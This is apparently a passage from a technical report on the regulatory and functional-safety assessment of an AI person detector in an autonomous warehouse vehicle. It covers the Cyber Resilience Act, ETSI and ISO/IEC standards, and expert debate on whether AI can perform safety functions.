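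The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, affects the vehicle sooner. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. When the model's publisher announced that it had been broken into, the maker's lawyer would have had about a day to decide whether this duty applied.

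The Act's other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components, keep a software bill of materials listing at least the direct dependencies, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long customers will use the product. The Act covers only cybersecurity, so a detector that is secure but misses crouching people could satisfy it.

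### What conformity the maker can show in December 2026

| Document | Kind | Position | What the vehicle's maker can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Reporting duties apply, and most others start in December 2027 | A working procedure for reports |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Will reach machinery through machinery law, probably in 2028 | Evidence prepared early |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard | Published and long established | Conformity of the scanner, brakes and speed supervisor |
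| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Published in December 2025 | A self-assessment against each requirement |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Voluntary specification | Committee draft in spring 2026 | No conformity until publication |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the IET's guidance | Advice | Published in 2024 | Reasons for its design choices |

ETSI intends TS 104 216 to be the assessment method for EN 304 223, though in January 2026 Wired-Gov described the method as still in development. It should reduce disagreement between assessors, because it can specify what to examine for each requirement and what counts as a pass. A maker that claims to have passed should name the published version its assessor used. If the maker cannot, the assessor can work through EN 304 223 directly. For example, to check the requirement to re-run a released model's evaluations, the assessor can ask for the scores, the date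 and the hash of the file. The assessor should also check the recommendations, since a company can meet every requirement without ever showing that it can restore a known good state.

ETSI (2026) also has a method for continuous assessment, TS 104 008, because it considers one-off audits no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. The vehicle's detector changes only with a new release, so assessing each release can cover the model. The warehouses change between releases, so the assessor should also ask for the monitoring records.

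TS 22440 should eventually be the most useful document for this vehicle, because it turns the material in TR 5469 into requirements. According to BSI, a joint group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing it, and it will cover how security threats can affect safety. In spring 2026, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, listed part 1 (requirements) and part 2 (guidance) as planned documents. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. None of these entries records a publication, and a committee draft normally still faces another vote, so an assessor in December 2026 should treat all three parts as drafts unless the ISO catalogue shows otherwise.

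Two sources can mislead a buyer about the draft's status. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, an older catalogue entry, marks the project as deleted in May 2024, but only an earlier single document was deleted, and the work continued in three parts. Nemko's *ISO IEC TS 22440*, a page from a testing and certification company, offers help with compliance and "certification preparation". Preparing for a draft is sensible, but a maker that claims to comply with it has shown only that it followed a text that may still change.

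### Can AI carry a safety function?

Specialists disagree about whether a model whose reasoning nobody can follow may perform a safety function, or may be used only under a conventional system that keeps people safe without relying on it.

Ladkin (2024) takes a sceptical view in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. Engineers can check most software built on explicit logical rules with standard methods, but the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical evidence could in theory fill the gap, though Ladkin calls its use for safety-related software controversial. He wants an AI controller to be accurate on every input within its operating envelope, not just on average, and a model that other software consults to be accurate on every query that software will send. He also values models that can output a chain of reasoning for a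 person to check. He admits that it is an open question how to translate all this into the risk figures that standards use.

The IET is more flexible. It recommends applying existing standards to as much of the system as possible. Where they do not fit, engineers should identify equivalent principles and justify the equivalence. If that also fails, they should restrict the AI to areas that do not affect safety. The IET adds that AI could make new safety functions possible, and that occasional wrong decisions may be tolerable where the consequences are low or where the AI detects dangers that nothing detected before. Supporters of such uses would have to show that the whole system is safer with the AI than without it.

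Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects the burden of proof to shift. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), a post written as the TS 22440 group prepared to meet, he says that anyone defending the use of AI in safety today would have to explain why they took the risk, and suggests that one day they might have to explain why they did not use it. He wants managed requirements, controlled configurations and solid proof that the concept is valid, and would not accept a system merely because it behaved well on some data.

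The two camps disagree mainly about whether a sample of good behaviour can replace an explanation. For the warehouse detector, much can be decided from the sample alone. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000, each warehouse has 500 encounters a day, and 18 vehicles there run for 16 hours each. That is one missed person per 576 vehicle-hours. Because people cross the vehicle's path all day, IEC 61508 would rate the function by dangerous failures per hour, and even safety integrity level 1 allows only one in 100,000 hours. The detector's failure rate is about 170 times too high. If only one missed person in ten were in the vehicle's path, it would still be 17 times too high.

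To reach level 1 by testing alone, the maker would need a detector that misses about one person in 170,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would mean testing it on around 500,000 independent people without a miss. The IET also considers testing alone unlikely to demonstrate the integrity these standards require.

The sceptics are therefore right about this detector when it is the only protection. The dispute matters much less if the maker does not ask the assessor to rely on the detector. At 1 metre per second the scanner is enough on its own, and the detector adds protection that nobody has to quantify. At 3 metres per second, anyone the detector misses gets hit, and by either side's standards the maker's file lacks the proof it would need.

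Public evidence from real systems does not yet include an easy precedent. Ladkin's examples of AI in safety-related systems are mostly trials, and none is a certified component. In one, NASA modified an MD-11 airliner so that a neural network translated the pilot's normal commands into engine thrust, and the aircraft landed in 1995 under engine power alone. For a later fighter aircraft project, engineers ran large numbers of randomised simulations across the range of flight conditions. Human pilots flew both aircraft over sparsely populated desert, so the trials show that such control can work but give little help in judging whether an AI system is safe in a warehouse full of people.

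Ladkin's account of a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is closer to the vehicle's problem. An experimental Uber car detected a woman pushing a bicycle, but its classification of her kept changing in the five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled the automatic braking installed by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, and its own system braked only a fraction of a second before impact. The accident shows the danger of removing an independent protection because the AI seems to make it unnecessary, though one accident cannot settle the dispute.

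If the vehicle's maker cites a certified product as a precedent, the assessor should ask for the certificate's scope and the assessment report. A certificate for a camera may cover the electronics but not the model that interprets the images.

The assessor could then accept the vehicle at 1 metre per second in every aisle, provided that the remote command can only lower the limit and the scanner has its own safety case. The assessor should refuse 2 metres per second in the closed aisles until something other than the detector protects people when the positioning software is wrong. The approval should list the hashes of the tested files, exclude icy floors, and lapse if the maker changes the model, the camera or the scanner's settings outside the agreed change plan.
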